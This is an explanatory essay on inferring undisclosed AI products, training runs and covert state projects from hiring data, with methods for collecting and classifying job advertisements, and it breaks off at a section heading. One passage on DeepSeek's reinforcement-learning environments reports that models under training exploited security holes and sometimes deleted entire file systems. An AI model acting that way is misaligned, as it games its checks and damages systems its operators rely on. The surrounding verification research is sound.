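# Job Postings and Recruitment Data as Signals of Undisclosed AI Projects

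## What hiring data are and why they might expose an AI project

Hiring data are the public traces of recruitment, such as job advertisements, official filings like visa applications, and profiles on professional networks. Analysts read them for signs of work that an employer has not announced. In early March 2026, for example, OpenAI, which sells the chatbot ChatGPT, was looking for a "Camera ISP Software Engineer". An ISP, or image signal processor, turns the raw output of a camera sensor into a usable picture. A web chatbot doesn't need one, and Denain and Hutcheson (2026) took the vacancy as a sign of a device with a camera in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, a study for the research organization Epoch AI. OpenAI's posting, *Camera ISP Software Engineer, Consumer Devices*, supports this reading because it places the job in a team whose work runs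 from the first circuit boards to mass production.

The inference was sound, but it revealed less than it might seem to. The hardware project was already public, because OpenAI had announced in 2025 that it was buying io, the hardware start-up of the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for $6.5 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026). MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) had also relayed a press report of the camera in February. Nor does an advertisement that names a component identify the product. In July, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*, relayed Bloomberg's account of a speaker with a camera, a battery and moving parts, while The Phoblographer, a photography site, looked at the same vacancy and another for camera firmware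 and concluded that OpenAI was probably building a camera of its own.

### Three kinds of undisclosed project

An undisclosed AI project is one whose existence or purpose its organization has not made public. Most such secrecy is lawful and ordinary. Organizations differ considerably in what they want to hide and from whom.

The most familiar case is a known company developing a secret product. In November 2026 Apple advertised for a senior engineering manager to build "agentic" tools, meaning software that carries out tasks by itself. Washenko (2026) reported on the listing in *Job posting seemingly confirms Apple is working on its own AI agent*. According to the Free Press Journal's *Apple To Build Proactive AI Agent to Challenge Meta, OpenAI & Google*, the agent would browse websites, switch between apps, run commands and write code, and Bloomberg had already reported the plan. A company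 in this position wants to keep features and launch dates from competitors, and perhaps from customers who would otherwise put off a purchase, but its name, offices and careers page are public.

An unannounced training effort is everything that goes into a new AI model before its developer announces it, including the people, chips, data and months of work. Developers produce a model through a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) until they fit the data. Large models need a cluster, which is a group of AI chips networked to work on one computation. A developer may be open about building AI and still want to conceal from rivals how large its next model is, what method it uses and when it will be ready. Where export controls apply, the origin of the chips may be sensitive too.

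Job postings give only indirect evidence of undisclosed AI projects. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) found a DeepSeek advertisement for a data center job in Inner Mongolia. The advertisement is evidence of computing infrastructure, but it does not show what the infrastructure is for, since a data center can train a new model or serve users of existing ones. Wu and colleagues found no evidence on whether Chinese start-ups rent computing power abroad, the question that matters most to export-control officials.

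Readers can also easily infer a training effort from company prose alone. In October 2026, a SpaceX advertisement that mentioned building "superintelligence" set off speculation about a new model, as Semana's *¿Una nueva IA superinteligente?* reports. The advertisement also listed the Colossus supercomputers and the Grok models, which were already public, and the company made no official comment. SpaceX could have published the same words with no new training effort under way, so they are very weak evidence of one.

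A covert project is an undisclosed AI project that its owner deliberately hides from rivals or inspectors, typically in breach of an agreement. Arms-control researchers worry in particular about covert state projects. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes a government that is very good at security, may have secret data centers, and runs a programme that inspectors may not suspect exists. The paper contrasts this with established developers such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which inspectors could name in advance without being certain what the staff are doing. A covert state project has to conceal its existence, site and people from foreign intelligence services as well as inspectors, and it is not obliged to advertise jobs on a careers page.

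### Why look at people at all

Reading hiring data is a form of open-source intelligence, which means drawing conclusions from information that anyone can lawfully obtain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that sources such as social media posts and news reports could reveal the construction of a hidden data center, especially alongside inspections of suspect sites. Scher is more guarded and expects open sources to work against rule-breakers who are not really hiding, such as researchers who keep publishing out of conviction.

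Buildings and chips are more obvious things to look for than hiring data, but searches for them leave large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that an Epoch AI survey of large data centers located the facilities that house about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They report that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip), but might miss smaller ones. Research can need far less computing capacity than that, too little for satellites to detect. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop.

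People are the other input, and few have the right skills. Scher puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI at thousands or tens of thousands; *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which also counts experts in chip design and manufacture, gives a figure of hundreds to thousands. In a group that small, somebody may notice when several members take jobs at the same obscure employer. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller facilities employ fewer people and so leave fewer traces. Staffing evidence therefore becomes scarce at about the same facility sizes as satellite evidence does. It may become scarcer still if AI systems take over a large share of AI research, as Scher expects.

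### From decision to release

*Disclosing Labor Demand* (Sran, 2023), a working paper on what employers reveal in job advertisements, describes the early steps a project normally goes through before the public hears of it. A firm decides on a project and finds that it lacks someone it needs, such as an engineer. The project's manager then works with the human resources department to write an advertisement and plan the search, and lawyers may check the text. Investor relations staff, who routinely consider what outsiders can infer, usually take no part.

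| Step | What an outsider can see | How an organization can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Nothing, unless the organization announces it | It cannot |
| Vacancy | Nothing | Reassign or retrain existing staff |
| Advertisement | Duties, skills, place, often pay | Use a headhunter or approach candidates privately |
| Hire | A visa filing, if the recruit is a foreigner who needs one | Recruit citizens, or use contractors |
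| Updated profile | New employer, job title, starting month | The recruit keeps no profile, or leaves it alone |
| Training run | Very little in hiring data | Build the product on an existing model |
| Release | The model or product itself | Keep the system for internal or state use |

Job advertisements are valuable mainly because they are usually the earliest step an outsider can see. They are also among the easiest steps to skip. *Pay and Beyond* (2025), a study of ten million US advertisements, acknowledges that its data miss employers who train their own staff or bring in outside contractors. Large companies can also borrow people from another division. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, advertises few sales jobs, which Denain and Hutcheson attribute to the parent company's existing sales force, which already distributes the Gemini models. An analyst would therefore be wrong to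 conclude from the lack of advertisements that there are no plans to sell the models.

Hiring does not always come before a training run. A developer with a full research team may begin a run without hiring anyone, then recruit salespeople while it is in progress. A government can assign scientists it already employs and go from decision to training run without any public sign. The absence of job postings is therefore weak evidence against a secret product or an unannounced training effort, and even weaker evidence against a covert state project.

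### What each source measures

Job advertisements record intended hiring. Denain and Hutcheson warn that a team with twenty open roles could be large and growing or might not exist yet, and that one listing may produce one recruit, ten or none. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026), a study of privacy jobs, treats job advertisements as "institutional signals rather than direct measures of employment", partly because such data can over-represent highly skilled work. Job titles can also mislead. DeepMind was seeking nuclear physicists in October 2026 to help prevent dangerous misuse of AI, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists*, but the job title alone could suggest work on a reactor or a weapon.

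Official filings show which hires an employer has sought permission to make. In the United States, an employer that wants to hire a skilled foreign worker on an H-1B visa must first file a labor condition application with the Department of Labor, giving the job title, workplace and wage. The department publishes the data. Employers have less freedom with the wording than in an advertisement because they are making statements to a government. However, a certified application does not prove that a hire took place, and the data omit recruits who do not need a visa. The data are therefore likely to contain no records of a covert state project staffed by the state's own citizens.

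Profiles on professional networks come closest to recording who currently works where. Economists already use them in bulk. For example, *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) draws on an OECD.AI series on the migration of AI skills, which counts moves per 10,000 LinkedIn members. But members write their own profiles, in their own words, and update them when they choose. A new recruit at a start-up has reasons to announce the job, while someone who has just joined a secret government laboratory has good reason not to mention it.

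### Why employers reveal anything

A company could avoid much of this exposure by advertising for "an engineer" with no further detail, but it would get worse applicants. Sran quotes an industry figure that about 3% of people who open a very short advertisement apply, compared with 12 to 15% for one of around 5,000 characters. The comparison is rough, since long and short advertisements probably differ in other ways, but the direction is plausible because skilled people want to know what they would be working on.

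Competitors also read job postings. Sran describes how Twitter advertised in July 2020 for an engineer to join a team, codenamed Gryphon, that was building a subscription platform. The press reported the posting, and Twitter's shares rose by more than 8%. Within a couple of hours, the company had removed every mention of the platform. It later restored the original text, presumably because the project was already public.

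Job postings disclose more as they describe skills more precisely, as George Mason University (2024) shows in an account of research by Yi Cao and three co-authors. An employer can ask for someone "to build machine learning tools", or more specifically for Python and decision trees for credit card risk. If it asks for experience with random forests, a particular statistical method, to predict defaults across a whole portfolio of cards, a rival learns both the product and the technique. Cao's team found that firms facing intense technological competition named on average 27 more specific skills, although such firms might be expected to write vaguer postings.

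*Disclosing Labor Demand* (Sran 2025), the published version of the working paper, reports that private firms and firms that redact their official disclosures write shorter advertisements than comparable employers, and that anonymous advertisements are more common in industries that rely on trade secrets. After a 2016 US law strengthened trade-secret protection, firms asked for more skill in innovative jobs but gave less context about the work. These findings are compatible with those of Cao's team, who counted specific skills, because Sran measured how much a firm writes beyond its list of requirements, which is where a sentence about Gryphon would go. An employer can lengthen the list and cut the explanation in the same advertisement. If AI companies behave like the manufacturers in Sran's sample, the skills they ask for will be a better guide to a hidden project than anything they write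 about it.

Both studies also suggest conditions that change this trade-off. Sran found that the shift toward vaguer postings was weaker in tight labor markets, where suitable candidates are hard to find, and the market for experienced AI researchers is surely tight. However, George Mason University reports that competition had a much weaker effect among firms whose patents break with earlier technology. Cao's team speculates that these firms have too much to lose. The projects an analyst would most like to find may therefore have the least informative advertisements.

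Some details appear in job postings because the law requires them. Several US states require employers to state pay, and *The Impact of Pay Transparency in Job Postings on the Labor Market* finds that these rules raised the share of advertisements with salary information by 30 percentage points. OpenAI's *Camera Software Engineer, Consumer Devices*, a vacancy related to the image processor one, offers $293,000 to $325,000 plus equity, from which a reader can at least infer that the company wants somebody senior.

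All of this applies to employers who compete for staff in an open market. These include companies with a secret product and most companies with an unannounced training effort. A state that can order its scientists to a closed site gains little from advertising jobs and can simply choose not to. Before giving any weight to a suggestive vacancy, an analyst therefore needs to know how often such signals have proved right and how easily the organization could have hidden them.

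## Working out what staff a training effort needs

An analyst needs to know what work a training effort involves to judge whether a job posting suggests one. Much of that work has no obvious connection with AI, and much of it is also done at companies that only run existing models for customers (inference). The skills worth looking for are those that a training effort needs and most other employers do not.

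### The work, part by part

A training effort first needs people to work on data. Language models learn by predicting text, and somebody has to collect that text, remove duplicates and low-quality material, and decide how much of each kind to use. This takes more people than one might expect. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) credits 20 people with data engineering on a South Korean model and 18 with engineering the model itself.

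Distributed training means dividing one training run among many chips. A large model does not fit in the memory of a single chip, so engineers split up the model, the data or both, and have the chips exchange results at every step. They can hardly test such methods on a small machine. Barnett (2025) estimated the hardware needed to develop 36 technical advances used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. One of these advances, ZeRO, divides the training software's records among many chips instead of giving each chip a full copy. Its inventors needed negligible computation but hardware equivalent to about 50 H100 chips, because they were testing how the chips worked together.

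Chip-level programmers write kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as multiplying matrices. FlashAttention, also in Barnett's catalog, produces the same mathematical result as earlier code but runs faster, mainly because it moves less data in and out of memory. Companies that only serve models to customers want fast kernels just as much.

Cluster engineers connect the chips and keep them working. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary, that training with 2025 algorithms needs far more bandwidth between chips than inference does, so slow cables would effectively limit a group of chips to inference. An employer that wants experts in very fast networks is therefore more likely to be training a model.

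Long training runs also break down, sometimes because a chip fails and sometimes because numerical problems stop the model from learning. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, credit two techniques with keeping training stable but admit that they do not fully understand why either works. People learn to handle such failures by working on long runs, which is one reason employers ask for experience and not just a degree.

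Reinforcement learning is a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model needs environments to practice in, each with a task, a simulated workspace and a way of checking the answer. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes running millions of workspaces at once. The team wrote its own software to place these on machines, and had to protect the system from the models under training, which exploited security holes and sometimes deleted the entire file system. This work requires specialists in operating systems and security, and an advertisement for one might not mention model training.

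A building that houses thousands of AI chips needs a large electricity supply and usually liquid cooling, so someone has to hire electrical and mechanical engineers. The employer may be a landlord or contractor rather than the AI developer.

### Which skills point to large-scale training

The table ranks these skills by how specifically they indicate large-scale training. The order is a judgment about the tasks, not a measured frequency.

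| Rank | Skill in the advertisement | Who else hires for it | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training one model across thousands of chips | Very few, mainly cloud and chip companies that support large developers | Large-scale training, past or planned |
| 2 | Very fast cluster networks; restarting long jobs after failures | Scientific supercomputing centers; companies that serve very large models | Probably training |
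| 3 | Collecting and filtering text on the scale of the whole web | Search engines, data vendors | Probably training of a new model from scratch |
| 4 | Reinforcement-learning environments | Companies that adapt existing models; vendors that sell environments | Training, but of unknown size |
| 5 | Chip-level programming | Inference companies, chip makers, scientific computing | Heavy use of AI chips for some purpose |
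| 6 | Data-center power and cooling | Every large data center | A big building |
| 7 | "Machine learning", without details | Banks, retailers, consultancies | Almost nothing |

Training across thousands of chips comes first because the work changes in kind as the number of chips grows. If a chip fails once in five years on average, a group of eight runs for more than seven months between failures, while a cluster of 10,000 has five or six failures a day. One fault can stop a whole training run because all the chips work on the same computation. A company that serves a chatbot may also own 10,000 chips, but it runs many separate copies of the model, and a fault usually takes out only one of them.

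Few people have had the chance to learn how to handle training on a thousand chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so a thousand would cost more than $30 million. An employer that asks for experience on this scale presumably has such a cluster, is renting one or expects to get one. However, employers can ask for more experience than they need, and an ambitious start-up might copy the wording from a larger rival.

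"Machine learning" is a loose description in a job posting, because a company could truthfully advertise for machine-learning staff even if none of its employees could build and train a model from scratch. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, searched for people with that ability in the employee profiles of 403 consultancies that appeared to offer machine-learning services. Their central estimate was 1,121 among nearly 3.3 million employees, or about one in 2,900, with an 80% confidence interval of 252 to 3,165. They detected nobody with that ability in 126 of the companies.

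An analyst would need to broaden Schons and colleagues' definition. They wanted people who could do research on AI safety, so their instructions for screening profiles rejected anyone who programs AI chips or operates machine-learning systems without also designing models. A training effort needs both kinds of worker, so the filter would discard much of the evidence in the second and fifth rows of the table.

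Training and inference staff are also less distinct than they appear in the table. *Cosmos 3* (2026), a report on models for robots and other physical systems, lists infrastructure staff under separate headings for training and serving, but at least six names appear under both. Reinforcement learning makes the distinction even less clear, because a model has to generate many attempts before it can learn from them. DeepSeek alternates between training and inference on the same chips. An advertisement for an inference engineer is therefore weak evidence of training, and certainly not evidence against it. An employer that begins advertising for several of the top four skills together deserves more attention than one with a single striking vacancy.

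### How large the teams are

Model reports often end with a list of contributors, which gives a rough idea of how many people the work takes, though the numbers vary enormously. *Motif-Video 2B* (Cheung, Ha and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 people for a small video model, only one of them marked as infrastructure staff, and acknowledges the makers of ready-made tools for managing the computing and preparing the data. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) names 93 people for a model with ten billion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* credits about 270 people in research and engineering and another 48 in business and compliance, while *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, published later in 2026, credits about 465 in research and engineering alone. For earlier models, Scher and colleagues give 470 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, 559 authors for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,135 contributors to Google's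 Gemini 1.5.

Counting the entries in a paper's contributor lists can overstate how many staff the developer had on the project. *K2-Horizon* (Han, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives separate lists for three stages of data work, with 58 entries in total but only 35 different people. Some lists also include people the developer does not employ. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) names 52 people, 12 of whom belong to universities and not to Upstage, the South Korean company behind the model.

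Developers also differ over who deserves credit. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026) includes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in one long alphabetical list, while *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Knutsen, Prutianova and colleagues, 2026) puts him in a separate group of sponsors. *Orca* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) credits two people for brand management. DeepSeek thanks its testers but doesn't list them as authors. Technicians who maintain the cooling systems are unlikely to be credited at all.

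The length of a paper's author list also doesn't show how big the model is. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, more than sixty times as many as STEP3-VL-10B, but its paper lists 199 authors, only about twice as many.

The lists are more useful for comparing one developer's successive projects. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (Cheon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) lists 60 people, ten of whom had changed affiliation by publication. The report on its successor, A.X K2, followed seven months later and lists 43 people, 35 of whom were on the first list. Those 35 include both people whom Baek and colleagues credit with computing infrastructure. Five of the eight new people had changed affiliation by publication, which may mean that they were interns or on short contracts.

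Someone watching the company's recruitment for signs of a second model could therefore have found very little, and nothing in the infrastructure roles that matter most. An established developer can apparently begin an unannounced training effort with its existing staff. By contrast, DeepSeek's later report lists nearly 200 more researchers and engineers than its earlier one, though some of that increase could come from giving credit more generously. A newcomer, or a state without an existing laboratory, has no earlier team to reuse, so hiring is harder to avoid.

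### How many people could do the work

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They added up the 2,708 contributors to six well-known models, then allowed for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that do not publish enough detail to count. The total therefore has all the faults of contributor lists. It is also becoming outdated, since it includes only the 199 authors listed for V3 from DeepSeek, whose latest list is more than twice as long. The figure is good enough only to show that the group numbers in the thousands and not the hundreds of thousands.

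They think that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to progress at the frontier. The evidence for this is weaker. They describe it as a common belief and cite David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a leading model with a very large computing budget. This is one executive's opinion about whom he would trust, and it doesn't show that a project without any of those people would fail.

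Wider definitions give much larger numbers. Scher and colleagues cite about 70,000 attendees at the top AI conferences, around a million employees at the relevant hardware companies, and perhaps tens of millions of people with some basic technical knowledge of AI.

The relevant number depends on the project. If an unannounced training effort is meant to beat the best existing models, it probably needs some of the critical few hundred, and competitors will notice when they move. A covert state project meant only to match last year's models could draw on a wider pool of people whom no foreign analyst has heard of. The count of consultants by Schons and colleagues suggests that such people exist outside the famous laboratories. But their test was whether someone could build and train a model like GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and that is a much easier task than running a cluster of 10,000 chips.

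### Projects too small to need visible hiring

Some important AI research needs hardly any of the staff in the table. Scher cites an estimate from Barnett's catalog that about half of such advances took fewer than eight H100-equivalents. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, came from experiments on single machines with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025, based on the price that Scher and colleagues give. A few existing employees could work on such a machine without a cluster engineer or an electrician, and without their employer advertising a job.

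This sets a lower limit on what hiring data can reveal. The limit matters most for covert projects, because an agreement might ban the research itself and not only the large training runs. It matters little for secret products, which need designers, testers and salespeople even when the research effort behind them is small.

The result may understate the compute that research needs. Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, not the failures that came before them or the larger tests that often came after. He could not include the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and he left out reinforcement learning and other later stages of training. But the researchers in his sample had no particular reason to save compute, and he expects that people under a strict limit would find ways to use less.

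The hardware used to develop these advances roughly doubled each year. Barnett calculates that if this continued to 2028, developing the typical advance would take about 1,000 H100-equivalents. Scher adds that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers have to test them at scale before relying on them. A handful of people might make a discovery in secret, but they would still need thousands of chips, and specialists to run them, to build a leading model with it.

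### When AI systems do some of the research

Hiring signals depend on bigger projects needing more people, which becomes less true as AI systems take over parts of the work. An organization can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow, and those copies do not appear in visa filings or on LinkedIn. Scher considers AI systems that do research much harder to detect than human researchers, especially if the systems are small models that run on consumer hardware.

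DeepSeek has automated much of one job in the table, building reinforcement-learning environments. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes the process for coding tasks. One AI agent checks whether a public software project is suitable and designs tasks around it. Another sets up the workspace and removes anything that would give away the solution. Several more then attempt the task while an inspector looks for mistakes and ways to cheat, and a repair agent fixes what the inspector finds. People still supply some of the raw material, including records of their own coding sessions and examples of the model's failures, but a developer without this process would presumably need more engineers to produce the same number of tasks.

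The labor saved by such automation is harder to estimate. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that when DeepSeek asked 85 of its developers and researchers whether V4-Pro was ready to be their main coding model, 52% said yes and 39% leaned toward yes. On 30 tasks drawn from the company's engineering work, the model's pass rate was 67%, compared with 70% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The company chose the tasks, ran the test and surveyed its own employees, who had an interest in the product. Even if the figures are accurate, they measure whether engineers would use the model rather than how many engineers the company can do without.

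Outside measurements are scarcer and go out of date quickly. In the summer of 2025, Schons and colleagues gave eight consultancies a three-day task in AI safety research, and three scored above 90%. With help from a staff member of METR, an organization that tests AI systems, they gave the same task to agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and none scored above 40%. Both models are now more than a year old, so the result is a poor guide to what an automated research team could do today.

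So far automation does not seem to have made the leading teams smaller. DeepSeek's contributor list grew by nearly 200 names between the two reports, while the company was automating the construction of environments. It may have used the time saved to attempt more. But a drop in job advertisements at a leading developer is now harder to interpret, because the company might have cancelled a project or automated part of it.

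The effect could be larger for covert state projects. A government that cannot recruit experienced researchers abroad without attracting attention might use a capable model to do some of their work. How much this would help depends on whether chips or ideas are the main constraint on progress, which Scher notes has no public answer. If chips are the constraint, a project with automated researchers still has to build large data centers, which satellites can find. If ideas are the constraint, a small team with a modest number of chips could get much further than its size suggests, and neither its hiring nor its buildings would reveal it.

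## Collecting and reading job advertisements

If a project still needs people, an analyst can look for its job advertisements. The analyst first lists the names under which the organization hires, then saves dated copies of its careers pages, adds job boards and visa filings, removes duplicates, classifies the roles and compares them over time. Mistakes carry forward, so if the first list leaves out a subsidiary, careful classification later will not recover its vacancies.

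### Finding every name the employer uses

Large organizations often hire through subsidiaries. Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, studied 14 million vacancies that Chinese listed companies and their subsidiaries advertised between 2018 and 2022. They used a financial database to match each subsidiary to its listed parent company. An analyst can build a list of one organization's subsidiaries from company registers and annual reports. This works less well for private companies, which disclose less. DeepSeek, for instance, is not listed and would be missing from a sample like theirs.

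Some advertisements don't name the employer. *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025) cites a University of Virginia review that found no employer name in 36% of records in Lightcast, a commercial dataset widely used by economists. Software can sometimes recover the name from the text, but not if a recruitment agency has left out its client's name. An incomplete list of names usually produces a visible mismatch, such as a large new office for which nobody seems to be hiring.

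### Saving careers pages

When the company is already known, its careers page is the best single source. The page has the full original wording and is usually up to date, but it shows only current vacancies, so tracking changes over time requires saved copies. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine has old versions of many careers pages, saved at irregular intervals.

*Analyzing Job Posting Data to Investigate the African Labor Behind AGI Hype*, published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, describes how two reporters solved this problem while studying Mindrift, a company that recruits freelancers to correct and improve the answers of AI models. At first they copied its advertisements from LinkedIn with a commercial tool. LinkedIn sent them warnings, and the tool's maker considered the practice illegal, though the reporters argued that they were acting in the public interest.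 Then they noticed that the "apply" button led to Workable, the recruitment software that hosted the original advertisements. From there they could collect every posting daily, each with a unique identification number.

Daily copies still miss an advertisement that appears and disappears within hours, as the reference to Twitter's subscription platform did. The collecting program can also fail without warning. If a company redesigns its careers page, the program may find no vacancies, and the record will look like a hiring freeze. An analyst can recognize this error because every vacancy vanishes on the same day and many later return with their old identification numbers. Saving the whole page, not just the extracted fields, lets the analyst repair the gap.

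### Adding job boards and commercial datasets

Job boards include vacancies from employers whose careers pages the analyst did not think to watch. The National Labor Exchange (NLx), a non-profit US system, collects vacancies from more than 300,000 employers and passes them to state employment agencies and job sites. Federal contractors have to file their vacancies with state employment offices, and NLx helps them comply. This rule may expose some hiring that a contractor would have preferred to keep off the large job sites.

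Lightcast collects more advertisements but keeps its methods secret. In the University of Virginia's 2019 comparison, it had 24% more records than NLx for the same region and period, but 29% of its records were duplicates, compared with 6% at NLx. Without the duplicates, Lightcast had slightly fewer advertisements, about 88 for every 94 at NLx.

Researchers usually test such datasets against official statistics. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates job openings by surveying employers, and Meisenbacher and colleagues compare their totals with figures from the bureau and the Census. These checks can show that a dataset overrepresents some kinds of job. Online advertisements are biased toward skilled workers and large firms, which is a problem for most economists but only a minor one for somebody looking for AI engineers.

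Official statistics describe industries and regions, not named companies, so a dataset could match them closely and still miss half the vacancies at one AI developer. In the Virginia comparison, the regional totals of the two datasets had a correlation of 0.996, but that doesn't measure how well a dataset covers OpenAI's vacancies. A more useful test is to count how many of the vacancies on a saved copy of the company's careers page appear in the dataset for the same date.

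### Chinese job boards

Two large Chinese collections contain similar numbers of advertisements per year, though they cover very different numbers of sites. Chen and colleagues drew their sample from more than 200 million advertisements on three job sites, Zhaopin, 51job and Liepin, from 2015 to 2023. For *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025), Zeng, Wang and Sun bought 190 million from a data vendor, covering more than 500 sites from 2016 to 2022. That comes to about 22 million a year from three sites and 27 million from more than 500. Either a few sites carry most of the vacancies or the two collections removed duplicates in different ways.

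Neither collection is recent enough to reveal a project that began in 2025 or 2026, so an analyst has to gather current advertisements directly. This is harder in China than in the United States because Chinese job sites often show full advertisements only to registered users, may ask for a Chinese phone number, and tend to block programs that request many pages. The signs of a block are cut-off descriptions and the same few results repeated.

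Western job sites are a poor substitute for Chinese ones. Hilman and Koltai (2026), in *Occupational Convergence or Divergence?*, collected AI vacancies for ten countries, including China, from LinkedIn, Indeed and Glassdoor between December 2025 and May 2026. But LinkedIn closed its job service for mainland China in 2023. A Chinese sample from these sites probably leans toward multinational companies and will be of little use for studying domestic start-ups.

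### US visa filings

Researchers can check advertisements against visa filings because employers submit the filings for a different reason. The labor condition applications for H-1B visas include the employer's legal name, which can reveal a subsidiary missing from the first list. If the employer plans to place the worker at another company's site, the form also has a field for that company's name, so a contractor's filing can reveal its client.

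Simple counts of these applications are misleading because one application can cover several workers, and employers also file when they extend someone's stay or move an employee to another part of the country. An office move can therefore look like a burst of recruitment. The form separates new employment from continuing employment and changes of employer, and an analyst should count those categories separately. The Department of Labor publishes the data quarterly, which adds a delay, and employers may file up to six months before the job begins. An advertisement followed by a new-employment filing with a similar title, address and wage is much better evidence of a real vacancy than either record alone.

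### Removing duplicates

The same vacancy may appear on the company's page, on LinkedIn and on several sites that copy from both. Employers also repost old advertisements to move them back to the top of search results. An analyst who doesn't remove these duplicates can mistake one unfilled job for a hiring campaign.

Over-cleaning is also a risk. The Mindrift reporters began by merging similar job titles by hand but found that they were introducing their own interpretations. They went back to the raw records and grouped only advertisements with identical text. Their 5,770 postings had 238 different titles, and grouping by requirements and description left 144 distinct roles, with an average of 40 postings each. Merging the postings at the start would have removed the evidence of constant reposting.

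Keeping separate counts of postings and distinct roles is safest. Identical advertisements in London and Singapore may be for two vacancies, while two identical advertisements in London are more likely to be for one. If postings rise but distinct roles do not, the employer is probably advertising more heavily without planning new kinds of work.

### Turning text into data

Searching for keywords is the simplest way to classify advertisements, but it can easily misclassify them. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, searched US postings from July 2024 to June 2025 for 591 terms related to AI and then examined the words around each match. About 52% of the matching postings involved building or using AI. In another 14% or so, the employer was only telling applicants that it used AI in recruitment. These notices accounted for 95% of the mentions in food preparation, so a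 keyword count would wrongly classify a restaurant chain with a hiring chatbot as recruiting for AI work.

Roughly a quarter of the matching postings gave no clear context. They contained phrases such as "we are an AI-first company", which employers may write to attract candidates or investors. If a company adds such a sentence to its standard introduction, all its recruitment will suddenly appear to be for AI jobs. This error is easy to spot because the AI terms appear in the same sentence of every advertisement, including those for jobs unrelated to AI, such as receptionist.

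Keywords also miss skills that an employer describes indirectly. Chen and colleagues point out that a keyword search would count three skills in a request for Python and R for data analysis, but only one in a request for "relevant software" for data analysis. They instead match each sentence to the European skill taxonomy ESCO, a standard list with 13,939 entries. Their program uses the advertisement's title to assign it to an occupation, splits the text into sentences and discards those that do not describe skills. It then converts each remaining sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, compares this with the list for every skill, and keeps up to five close matches. They trained the program on example sentences written by the language model DeepSeek-V3.1. The paper names the accuracy measures but does not report the scores.

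Taxonomies lag behind the work they classify, which is a particular weakness for this purpose. Chen and colleagues compared the 2018 and 2022 editions of O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and found that tasks had changed in 46% of the occupations that kept their titles. A vacancy for someone to manage a training run on 10,000 chips might end up under "software developer", along with thousands of vacancies for website builders. Phrases in an advertisement that match nothing in the taxonomy are therefore worth a closer look.

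Meisenbacher and colleagues give a better idea of how accurate these methods are. They released a free set of programs, the Job Ad Analysis Toolkit, and used it to extract more than 10 billion pieces of information from 155 million NLx advertisements. One program finds sentences about skills and matches them to ESCO. Its first stage scored 98 out of 100 on examples set aside for validation, but the score fell to between 69 and 77 when three language models judged 20,000 newly sampled sentences. Some of the disagreement comes from the task itself, since two people who reviewed 170 disputed sentences agreed with each other only about three-quarters of the time.

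The team estimates that the whole process has a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.58, meaning that 14% of the skills it reports are wrong and it misses 42% of the real ones. This may be acceptable for tracking national trends, as long as the program misses about the same proportion every month. These errors are a much bigger problem for an analyst who needs to find one revealing sentence, so that analyst should also search the original text.

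Hilman and Koltai did most of the classification with GPT-OSS, an openly available language model. They gave it written instructions but no worked examples, and it identified the skills and occupation in each advertisement and whether any of the skills involved AI or data science. This method handles varied wording and several languages. But they used AI keywords to decide which advertisements to collect, so they left out any vacancy for a data-center electrician that didn't mention AI. Their collection also cannot show what share of an employer's vacancies involve AI, because it omits most of the vacancies that don't.

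Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false matches when the target is rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 advertisements concern large-scale training, and that a classifier finds nine of them but also flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 109 advertisements, 100 of them wrongly. The classifier is still useful, because a person can read 109 advertisements in an afternoon.

### Comparing shares over time

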